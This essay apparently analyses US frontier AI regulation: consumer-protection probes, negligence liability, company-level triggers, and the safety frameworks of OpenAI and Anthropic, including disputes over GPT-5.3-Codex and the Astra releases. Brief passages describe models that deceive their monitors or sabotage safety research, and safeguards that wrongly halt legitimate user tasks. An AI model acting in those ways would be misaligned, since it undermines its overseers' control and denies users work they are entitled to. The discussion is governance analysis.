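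CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that on 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed an investigation, opened that summer, into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. In mid-October it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. When the inquiry became public, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation, according to Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*.

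State officials are using similar laws. On 14 October, eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. The states claim that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe even though its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*).

Consumer law fits the most dangerous uncovered models less well. The FTC generally has no authority over non-profit bodies, which might exclude a university laboratory. The victims of a biological attack may never have bought or used the model, which would make it harder to treat their injuries as a consumer protection matter. And the agency usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act unless the company also broke a specific rule or an earlier order.

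Some legislators want a new duty with no compute or revenue threshold. Legal 500's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots As Products* (2026) describes a bill that would impose strict liability on chatbot providers and require them to ensure that their chatbots don't injure users. As of 10 November, neither house had passed it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) also calls for a duty of care for chatbot companies.

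Even the New Jersey duty would not cover Case B. The bill defines a chatbot as software that simulates human conversation, so a model that only produces genetic sequences probably wouldn't qualify. The duty also concerns injuries to users, while an engineered virus would mostly injure other people.

### Case B as a negligence claim

Suppose a small company in California trains the specialised biology model in Case B with 10^24 operations and lets anyone download its weights. A criminal uses the model to help design a virus, and a woman who catches it becomes seriously ill. If she sues the company for negligence, she must prove duty, breach, causation and harm.

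**Duty.** She must show that the company owed people like her a legal duty of care. California's general rule favours her, but the company would argue that it isn't responsible for a stranger's crime. OpenAI is making a similar argument in lawsuits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's claim that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. OpenAI also argues that chatbots aren't liable for criminal use of factual information, according to Field's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (2026).

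The biology company would have a weaker version of this defence. A general chatbot has many harmless uses, but a company whose tool is built to design viruses can easily foresee that someone might design a dangerous one. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that high training compute could show foreseeability, but this wouldn't help the woman, because this model was trained with little. Emails in which the company's staff discussed misuse would be better evidence for her.

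**Breach.** She must then show that the company was careless. American courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. On this test, leaving out the precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the reduction it would bring in the probability of harm, and L the size of the loss. Suppose the company could have vetted users and kept the weights private for $2 million, which would have removed a 1-in-10,000 chance of an outbreak costing $100 billion. Then P × L is $10 million and the company was careless. If the chance was 1 in 100,000, P × L is only $1 million and the company was not. Experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten about such a rare event, so the jury would have little firm evidence to go on.

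**Causation.** She must show that the outbreak would not have happened if the company had taken care. The company would say that the criminal could have used published research or another model instead. She may have no records to rebut this, because the criminal ran the model on his own computer. Even if she proves that the model was essential, a court might hold that the deliberate crime broke the chain of causation. She would reply that this crime was exactly the danger the company should have guarded against.

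Her illness clearly counts as **harm**. A restaurant that lost customers during the outbreak would probably recover nothing, because courts usually reject negligence claims for purely financial loss. Some courts also limit product liability to physical injury. In December 2025, a federal court applying New York law dismissed a gambling addiction claim for this reason, according to Mondaq. The company's total liability could therefore be far smaller than the outbreak's cost to society.

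Unlike any frontier trigger in force, negligence law applies to Case B. But the woman could easily fail to prove breach or causation, and the company knows this when it decides how much to spend on precautions.

### Vagueness

A developer can estimate its training compute in minutes, but it can't calculate whether a court will consider its safeguards reasonable. Schuett and colleagues observe that vague duties can make cautious companies do too much and risk-tolerant ones too little. They reply that the few companies at the frontier can handle the uncertainty. This doesn't answer the objection for small developers, each of which would have to pay for its own legal advice. Kaplow associates this cost with standards.

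A legislature could reduce that cost with a safe harbour, a published list of precautions that count as reasonable care unless the developer knows of some special danger. Most small developers could then follow the list as they would a rule, while the general duty would still apply to an unusual model. Someone would have to keep the list current, though, and a developer could claim it hadn't known its model was unusual.

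### Judgement after the harm

A negligence trial normally takes place after someone has suffered harm, which is far too late if the harm is a pandemic. Supporters of a general duty of care reply that the prospect of a lawsuit makes companies more careful in advance. But this works only if a company thinks that victims could trace the harm back to it and win in court.

A better reply is to let public bodies enforce the duty before harm occurs. SB 1047 would have allowed court orders against careless developers, the FTC can act on likely injuries, and Schuett and colleagues want continuous supervision. But officials must first learn that the model exists, which is also a difficulty with designation. Once they do, the duty may still help them act faster, since they can challenge the developer's conduct without first designating its model.

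Reasonable care may also fail to prevent the harm. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, raises the possibility that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, pose some risk to other people however carefully they are used. If a company takes every reasonable precaution and its agent still damages a stranger's computers, the stranger has no negligence claim. Strict liability would make the company pay anyway. It would also spare the court in Case B from estimating the probability of an outbreak, though the woman would still have to prove that the model caused her illness.

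### Developers who can't pay

Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can lose. Suppose a developer has $50 million in assets, and releasing its model carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million, but the developer's own expected loss is at most $50,000, because it would go bankrupt before paying the rest. A $1 million safeguard that removed the risk would bring society a net gain of $9 million on average, but would leave the developer at least $950,000 worse off. A company with $100 billion in assets could pay for the whole loss, so it would have good reason to buy the safeguard.

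Liability therefore often deters small developers least, and triggers are also most likely to miss them. Compulsory insurance could help, and Schuett and colleagues mention it as a possible measure without endorsing it. An insurer that might have to pay for a disaster could refuse to cover a release that lacked safeguards. However, insurers have little data for pricing such rare events and would probably cap what they pay. With a cap of $1 billion, the expected payout in this example would be $1 million, a tenth of the expected harm.

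Criminal penalties don't depend on a company's wealth. In September 2026 several US senators from both parties proposed making the makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable for misuse, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The threat of prison might persuade the head of a small company to install the $1 million safeguard. But criminal law generally requires clearer definitions and stronger proof than a negligence claim, so prosecutors would struggle to use it against a developer whose only fault was misjudging what reasonable care required.

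## The case for regulating the company instead of the model

A general duty of care legally binds small developers but often deters them least. Supporters of company-level regulation start instead with the largest developers. They want the law to identify the few companies that build the most advanced models and regulate each one's AI work as a whole. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, sets out this position in detail. It uses "entity" to mean a company or a group of closely related companies, and estimates that there are five to ten at the US frontier.

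### Why models and uses make poor targets

Ball and Ramakrishnan's case against compute triggers draws on OpenAI's o1, a September 2024 model that reasons at length before answering. It performs better when it uses more computing power to answer a question, but training compute doesn't include that power. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. A company could also run dozens of small models together on one task. Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume this is safer than running one large model.

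Basing the trigger on dangerous behaviour instead would reward developers for not looking for it. If evidence that a model deceives its trainers brought heavy duties, a company could avoid them by never testing for deception.

Some dangers also come from how a company operates. It might guard a powerful training method so poorly that a foreign government steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. In another of the paper's examples, a company has a highly capable autonomous agent that has no knowledge of dangerous, non-public biological data, and a much weaker model that does. Each model might pass a test on its own, but the company could create a serious risk by using them together.

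Use-based rules, which put duties on whoever applies AI to a task, have different weaknesses. If a model learned during training to deceive people, a hospital or bank that buys access to it has little chance of noticing. Legislators would also have to foresee which uses of a general-purpose technology will be risky.

Ball and Ramakrishnan add that such rules can burden far more people than rules for developers do. Their example is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required impact assessments for AI systems that materially affect access to jobs, loans and other services. On a literal reading, an employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

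### A trigger based on spending

The paper's sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Only work on broadly capable models counts, so a bank that spent $1 billion on fraud detection would not be covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the figure as an illustration and say a legislature could count only spending on computing power.

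They compare frontier AI with banking. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it does not normally become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. But a safe financial product can become risky overnight if the bank's own procedures fail, so regulators supervise the bank. An AI service is like the financial product because attackers keep finding new ways to manipulate it and its developer keeps changing it.

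Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect a spending trigger to need fewer updates than a compute trigger, since the leading companies change more slowly than their models. But a spending trigger has its own measurement problems. Suppose a company buys $1.2 billion of chips and spreads the cost over four years in its accounts. If the law counts the purchase price, the company crosses a $1 billion threshold, but if the law counts the annual charge of $300 million, it stays below unless it spends another $700 million on research. The choice of accounting method would matter little for a company that spends $10 billion a year, but a good deal for one near the threshold.

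A company might also divide its research among several firms to avoid regulation. Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of expert workshops on frontier AI in 2023, describe how people do the same in finance by splitting large payments to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already know how to look through artificial corporate structures, and that evasion would be obvious among so few companies.

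A legislature could also settle the question in the statute by requiring affiliates' budgets to be added together, as SB 53 does with their revenue. Two sister companies that spent $600 million each would then count as one developer spending $1.2 billion. Two independent companies that shared the cost of a model would still fall outside the rule, because neither controls the other.

### What the duties would cover

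Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range of possible duties without committing to any of them. The lightest is disclosure. The intermediate options are compulsory risk management plans, a chief risk officer who reports to the board, and independent auditors for the riskiest decisions. The strictest is supervision like that of nuclear power plants, with operating licences and continuous inspection.

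In their example of a disclosure duty, a covered developer would regularly report whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in *any* model it was training, storing or deploying, and how it had tested for them. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to greatly increase capability or create a serious risk. Because the duty would apply to the company rather than to each model, nobody would have to decide whether an altered model counted as a new one.

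The company-level rule would close the gap in Case A if the developer were a large laboratory. Suppose the laboratory distils its flagship into a smaller model, using 3 × 10^24 operations. The state laws would not require a transparency report on the smaller model, but the company-level rule would require the laboratory to disclose a dangerous capability in either model.

In Case D, the company never releases its model. California already receives risk summaries, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's duty would add regular reports on the model's capabilities and the tests used to assess them. If the company used the model to trade on financial markets, the regulator could also ask about the staff, trading strategies and other software involved, since the risk depends partly on them.

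Company-based regulation is less certain to cover specialised models. The paper sets aside narrow systems, such as those that classify images, and does not discuss specialised biology models like the one in Case B. A legislature could extend the duties to every model a covered company owns. But a firm that worked only on biology models would probably never become a covered company, because its research wouldn't count towards the $1 billion threshold.

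Covering a model also doesn't guarantee that it will be examined closely. A large laboratory may train hundreds of small models, and a duty to test each one thoroughly would be expensive. If the laboratory only had to report what it found, it could leave most of the models untested, though it would have to disclose how little testing it had done.

An earlier version of California's SB 53 came closer to this approach. According to the California State Assembly, that version defined catastrophic risk by reference to any foundation model of a large developer. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the amended bill, *SB 53* (2025), reports that legislators later dropped the smaller models to meet opponents' concerns. As a result, most of the final law's requirements for large companies concern their frontier models.

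### How "and" and "or" change coverage

The states' heavier duties depend on a joint test, which a developer meets only if it satisfies both conditions. Let M mean that the developer has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and R that its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The heavier duties apply if

M and R.

The developer in Case C trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and has revenue of $100 million. M is true and R is false, so the joint test fails and only the basic duties apply. If the law instead said

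M or R

the developer would owe the heavier duties, because one true condition is enough. In general, everyone who satisfies "M and R" also satisfies M, and everyone who satisfies M also satisfies "M or R". Adding a condition with "and" can therefore only narrow coverage or leave it unchanged, while adding one with "or" can only widen it or leave it unchanged.

Maldonado notes in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that New York's March 2026 amendments to the RAISE Act removed both the $100 million compute-cost floor and the coverage of distilled models. The floor was an additional requirement, so removing it widened the definition of a frontier model. The definition also became narrower in one respect, because distillation had been an alternative way to qualify.

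The amendments also replaced a test of total spending on training with the revenue test, which made a large difference to Case C. The model would have cost about $340 million to train at $2 per chip-hour. The original act's spending threshold was $100 million, so the developer would have owed the full duties under that act.

As *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out, the EU puts a model in the systemic-risk class if it passes the compute threshold, but can also include models below it. A developer whose model passes the threshold can contest the classification. In the states, a developer must pass the compute threshold and meet other conditions before the heavier duties apply.

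A pure company trigger leaves out M. Let S mean that a developer spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The table applies four possible tests to five developers. Where the test cases give no figures for revenue or spending, the table uses invented ones.

| Developer | M and R | M or R | S alone | M or S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, newcomer: $50 million revenue, $100 million AI spending | No | No | No | No |
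| Case C: $100 million revenue, $600 million AI spending | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Case D: above every line | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Large company with only efficient models: $5 billion revenue, $1.5 billion AI spending | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Retailer with a small AI team: $20 billion revenue, $30 million AI spending | No | Yes | No | No |

"M or R" covers Case C, but it also covers the retailer, whose AI work may be trivial. "M or S" covers Case C but not the retailer. A spending test alone misses Case C, so replacing the compute threshold with a company-size test would open a gap that a rule triggered by either condition could close.

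Legislators have a reason to prefer "and", however, because a second condition keeps the heavier duties on a small group as M becomes easier to satisfy. Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Toner and Fist describe another way to combine conditions, in which a law could cover many companies but let them earn an exemption by showing, for instance, that they behave responsibly. A developer would then be covered if M is true *and* it has no exemption, so it could be released from the duties for its conduct but not for being small.

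### The capable newcomer

None of the four tests covers the newcomer in Case A. Its training run would cost about $5.1 million at $2 per chip-hour, and the $1 billion threshold for research spending is nearly 200 times that. Staff and failed experiments would push a company's spending well above the price of its final run, but a small team could still easily stay below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to $50 million would cover this newcomer, but also many start-ups that Ball and Ramakrishnan want to spare.

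Bommasani and colleagues advise against general measures of company size because a small organisation can build an influential and potentially risky model, and they cite DeepSeek as proof. The problem is likely to grow as computing gets cheaper and algorithms improve, because a newcomer could then repeat the leaders' earlier work for a fraction of the price.

Groups that modify open weights would escape a company-level law even more easily. A company that used 10^22 operations to remove a model's safeguards would spend about $17,000 on computing. The law could require the original developer, if covered, to consider such changes before releasing the weights, but it would place no duty on the group that made the changes.

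a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, argues in *What Counts as an AI Startup* that powerful open models are already available abroad, including from China, and that developers can train or fine-tune them outside US jurisdiction. Any domestic law would be hard to apply to these developers, but a spending trigger would be harder still, because a foreign company's research budget may be visible only in its private accounts, while outsiders can download an open model and test it.

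Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their trigger would miss dangerous models if such models spread widely behind the frontier, and they write that they "do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate them. They think a second company-based law might work if only a manageable number of firms built these models, but doubt that the number would stay manageable for long. Strict limits on who may use or possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might achieve little without close international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan most confidently support heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure from attack.

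They still think the largest companies would need their own rules in such a world, because new kinds of risk would continue to appear at those companies first. That is a good argument for company-level regulation, but also an argument for supplementing it, and they accept that rules for models and uses would keep a role.

### Whether size stands for danger

Critics can object that spending measures wealth instead of danger. A company can spend $1 billion on harmless models, while a much poorer one builds a model that helps people make a weapon.

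Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the law constantly relies on proxies, meaning measurable facts that stand in for what legislators care about. Their proxy is spending on a specific activity, so it is more closely tied to the risk than general wealth would be. They also think the main purpose of regulation, for now, is to learn what the risks are. For that purpose, it makes sense to concentrate the government's few experts on the companies pushing furthest into unfamiliar territory. Their argument is much weaker for a danger that people already understand and can reproduce cheaply. For example, a regulator worried about models giving known kinds of help with biological weapons gains little from knowing which company has the largest budget.

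Revenue is less directly related to the danger than research spending is, but some people support using it as a threshold. a16z's *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds* observes that small AI teams often build costly models, so a cost threshold may not separate start-ups from large developers.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing the measure that fits the law's purpose. Revenue suits a legislature that wants to protect young companies from the cost of compliance. If the legislature mainly wants to find frontier risks, a start-up's large research programme matters much more than its low revenue in deciding whether to cover it.

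## The case for letting developers write their own triggers

A company-level law establishes who must manage the risk, but someone must still decide which capabilities are dangerous enough to require action. California, New York and Illinois leave that decision to the developer. Each large developer must publish and follow a safety framework in which it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards required when a model reaches them. The state determines which companies need a framework and which subjects it must cover, but the developer decides, for example, how much help with a cyberattack is too much.

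Before these laws, a developer that ignored its framework risked little more than bad publicity. Under SB 53 it risks a civil penalty, although it may still rewrite its thresholds if it publishes and justifies the change.

### Why legislators would trust the developer

Supporters call this arrangement "trust but verify", Bommasani and colleagues' 2025 phrase for the approach they recommended to California. They found that AI companies had no common norms about what to publish, so outsiders knew too little about the models. They concluded from the history of consumer products and energy that policy can draw on an industry's expertise if outsiders can reliably check its safety claims. They therefore combined disclosure with whistleblower protection, legal protection for independent researchers who test models, and a system for reporting harm after release.

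*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the Carnegie Endowment, appeared in November 2026, about a year after SB 53 became law. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators who act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. A framework law eases the dilemma because it produces evidence about the risks in the meantime.

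Suppose three developers use different tests to check whether their models can help with biological weapons, and one test misses a danger that the other two find. Officials can learn from the comparison, and the developer with the weak test can replace it within weeks.

Five versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its framework for catastrophic risks, took effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. No legislature could revise its rules that quickly, but a company can weaken a threshold as quickly as it can improve one.

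Singer and colleagues don't think SB 53 is enough. They want California to build up independent evaluation, make sure officials hear about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Several contributors to their Carnegie report have since joined organisations with a stake in the matter. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the 2025 report, now works at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the Carnegie report and co-wrote the proposal for company-level regulation, has joined OpenAI. Another contributor has joined California's Office of Emergency Services. The Carnegie report discloses these moves and states that the contributors finished their work on it first.

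### OpenAI's trigger for cyberattacks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It sets a High and a Critical threshold for each. The cybersecurity thresholds have governed several of the company's decisions in 2026.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole cyber operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Strong security controls; safeguards against misuse for outside release; safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use |
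| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls for this level |

Misalignment means that the model itself acts against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving the people who monitor it. Misuse means that a person uses the model to do harm.

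Testing starts with automated evaluations. For each one, OpenAI decides in advance what score would suggest a model may have reached the threshold. The company tests a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests and has the best tools available, because a determined attacker would try to do the same. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since somebody may later find a way to make it perform better. If the scores leave doubt, the company can order a "deep dive", such as attacks by expert testers or an evaluation by an outside organisation.

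Even after a high score, OpenAI makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, including how reliable the tests were. The trigger therefore starts with a rule that names a test and a pass mark, but the final decision rests on a standard.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and recommends what to do. The company's leadership appoints the group's members, who serve for one year at a time. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A board committee can review that decision, and the full board can reverse it. In doubtful cases, OpenAI's executives have the discretion that the Commission has in the EU.

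### Anthropic's trigger for automated research

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems with enough access and autonomy to commit serious sabotage, and one concerns AI that automates research. None of them covers cyberattacks.

For now, Anthropic applies the research threshold to AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. The company would also consider the threshold met if progress in AI accelerated dramatically, probably because AI was doing the research.

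Dramatic acceleration means at least a doubling of the rate of progress, and Anthropic explains the arithmetic with an example. Suppose that in an ordinary year developers train with three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient. Together these amount to a ninefold increase in effective scale. Two such years give

9 × 9 = 81,

so progress has doubled if the increase in one year is about 81-fold. An 18-fold increase would fall far short. The doubling must hold against both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. It must also be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling.

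Outsiders couldn't easily check this, because most of the figures are trade secrets and they would have to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI. Anthropic doesn't name a decisive test either, and says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

If a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic plans to log and analyse all critical AI development work, carry out ambitious security research, and assess the model's behaviour systematically. It would also publish its findings in a risk report that at least one outside expert reviews. Anthropic recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry but doesn't promise to meet it on its own. That standard calls for a strong argument that not even a state-backed team, or a malicious employee with full access, could use the model to cause a catastrophe.

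The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The officer also decides what unclear wording in the policy means. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, receive the risk reports. They have to approve a report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that competitors' models already create.

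### When a developer can't rule a danger out

A model that fails at a dangerous task in testing may still be able to do it, because the testers may have used poor instructions or given it too little time. Developers therefore sometimes treat a model as having crossed a threshold when they can't show that it is below it. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026. In the system card, the safety document for the launch, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High cybersecurity threshold, but treated it as High anyway.

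A small calculation with invented figures shows when this makes sense. Suppose the safeguards cost $50 million in delay and lost sales, and would prevent a $2 billion loss if the model really is dangerous. They are worth having whenever the chance that it is dangerous exceeds

50 ÷ 2,000 = 2.5%.

A developer that waited for proof would leave out the safeguards at 40% or 60%, when the case for them is already overwhelming. But a company that wouldn't have to pay for most of the damage might set its own cut-off much higher than 2.5%.

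Anthropic adopted a similar approach in October 2024. It stopped relying on tests specified in advance and required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its AI research threshold, but said that such conclusions were becoming harder to reach with confidence and were more subjective than it would like. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. The company therefore did some of the work the threshold called for without finding that the model had crossed it.

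Caution can also disrupt users' work. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its GPT-6 Astra model might mistake legitimate activity for misuse and slow or stop a long task unrelated to cybersecurity.

State law doesn't specify how a developer should treat a model when it is uncertain whether the model has crossed a threshold. A large developer in California could publish a framework under which a model crosses a threshold only once tests have proved it. The company could then release a model that it thought was probably dangerous and still comply with its framework.

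### What Anthropic changed about pausing

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy included a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk below acceptable levels (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 2.2, 2025). Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the old policy as including a commitment to pause.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February, ended that commitment for most situations. The company now separates what it will do whatever its competitors do from the measures it thinks the whole industry should adopt. It says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to the industry-wide measures.

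Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that has crossed its AI research threshold. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it must delay until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained or it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and Anthropic must delay until its own are at least as good.

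Neither promise applies to a close race in which one competitor is careless, because Anthropic would have no clear lead and its competitors would not all have strong safeguards. This is probably the most likely situation, since several companies are close together at the frontier, and the pressure to cut corners would be greatest in it.

Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models. This is a reasonable argument against a long pause when rivals are close behind, but a much weaker one against a delay of a few weeks to install a known safeguard, which would do little to weaken the company's position.

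Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company is basically "giving up on hard commitments" and will instead rely on arguments it finds reasonable. In April Anthropic clarified that it can still pause whenever it sees fit, and the July version adds that it would strongly consider pausing if that would make its models safer. But a law that holds a company to its framework can enforce only what the framework requires, so it can't make these optional pauses mandatory.

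### Three release decisions in 2026

OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra under its own written triggers. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold. It tightened security, began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework required the company to slow development.

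On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, and the company limited the most advanced cyber work to a group of testers. Two days later it released the model, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as much stronger protections against harmful cyber activity.

The framework required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it did not require OpenAI to limit access to trusted users. That was one of three ways it suggested of dealing with malicious users, along with making the model reliably refuse and catching misuse by monitoring. OpenAI could have argued that the other two were enough.

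It is less clear whether OpenAI did everything the trigger required. The 2025 text requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards for the Critical level, but the pause it announced on 7 August covered only some activities. OpenAI could answer that the new controls were those safeguards, or that the halt applied only after it had confirmed the rating. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, cites Astra and the Hugging Face incident as reasons to strengthen safeguards at every stage of training.

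No such trigger appears to have required Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview. The company's policy had no cybersecurity threshold. For biological weapons, it called for filters on dangerous requests and for vetting users who needed access without them, but not for withholding the whole model from the public. The two promises to delay applied only to models past the AI research threshold, and Anthropic's last recorded finding on that threshold before the release was that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. The policy therefore allowed Anthropic to limit the release but did not require it, and a general release with the usual filters would have been hard to call a breach of the framework.

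OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the company had dropped a planned October release after internal safety tests. If OpenAI rated the model Critical, as it did its predecessor, the framework barred release until the company judged the safeguards sufficient. Tests that exposed a serious weakness in those safeguards would then have required a delay. But OpenAI does not appear to have published a rating for the model or a decision under the framework. The company promises to publish its results for major *deployments*, so the public may never learn which trigger, if any, stopped the release.

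### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called GPT-5.3-Codex the company's first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity, Fortune (2026) reported on 5 February. Within days a watchdog group, the Midas Project, claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards that its own framework required, which OpenAI denied (Fortune, 2026).

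According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and used monitors to send suspicious traffic to a less capable model. These safeguards deal mainly with malicious users, but The Midas Project's complaint was about protection against the model itself, which might, for example, deceive its developers or sabotage safety research.

The dispute is about how to read two neighbouring columns in the framework's table. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" of a High model, with no further condition. The risks column describes models that could bypass OpenAI's own controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI applies the autonomy condition to the safeguards requirement as well, so on its reading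 a High model without such autonomy doesn't need the extra safeguards. It also called the wording ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report.

The Midas Project's reading seems better. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post from April 2025, identified cybersecurity as the only category that triggers these safeguards, which suggests that at least one early reader took the High rating itself to be the trigger.

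The framework's appendix supports the same conclusion. It lists claims that OpenAI could use to show that a model is adequately safeguarded against misalignment, including that the model can't act autonomously. If a lack of autonomy is a way to satisfy the requirement, it is odd to treat it as a reason why the requirement doesn't apply. The difference matters because a company that relied on the claim would need to support it with evidence in a safeguards report, whereas on OpenAI's reading it wouldn't need to show that its safeguards were sufficient at all.

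OpenAI's system card also weakens the company's case. It describes the High treatment as "activating the associated safeguards", and the table lists safeguards against misalignment for that level. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* cites this passage from the card in its argument.

None of this establishes that OpenAI broke the law. The words "in conjunction with" give some support to OpenAI's reading, and the company could say it followed the framework as it had always understood it. SB 53 also excuses an inaccurate statement that was reasonable and made in good faith. No public decision appears to have settled the matter. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards.

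Precise commitments make it easier for the Attorney General to prove that a developer broke them. The law therefore gives developers a reason to write vague commitments, and the Attorney General will have the most trouble enforcing the frameworks that most need it.

Developers can also leave demanding commitments out of the document they prepare for regulators. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI said its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic calls its scaling policy voluntary and addresses SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk in separate compliance documents. If either company broke a promise that appeared only in its voluntary policy, a court might first have to decide whether that policy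 was part of the framework the law required it to follow.

### Companies that define their own risks

The Midas Project objects more broadly that developers write the standards by which others judge them. OpenAI's framework, for example, counts a harm as severe only if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. California's definition of catastrophic risk requires only more than 50 such casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack that cost $5 billion could be a catastrophe under California's law and fall far below the harm for which OpenAI designed its thresholds. The company says its other safety measures cover lesser harms, but the thresholds don't trigger those measures.

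A company can also change a threshold as its models approach it. Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May 2026. Under the February version, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help a team with expert support cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Under the new version, the model must be able to substitute for scarce specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds in the world. A model that made an expert team much faster but couldn't replace a specialist the team lacked might have crossed the old threshold, but would not cross the new one. The revision also lowered the damage required, to a level comparable to COVID-19. Anthropic said the revision better tracks the threat it is worried about. That may be true, but Anthropic did not need an outside body's agreement to make the change.

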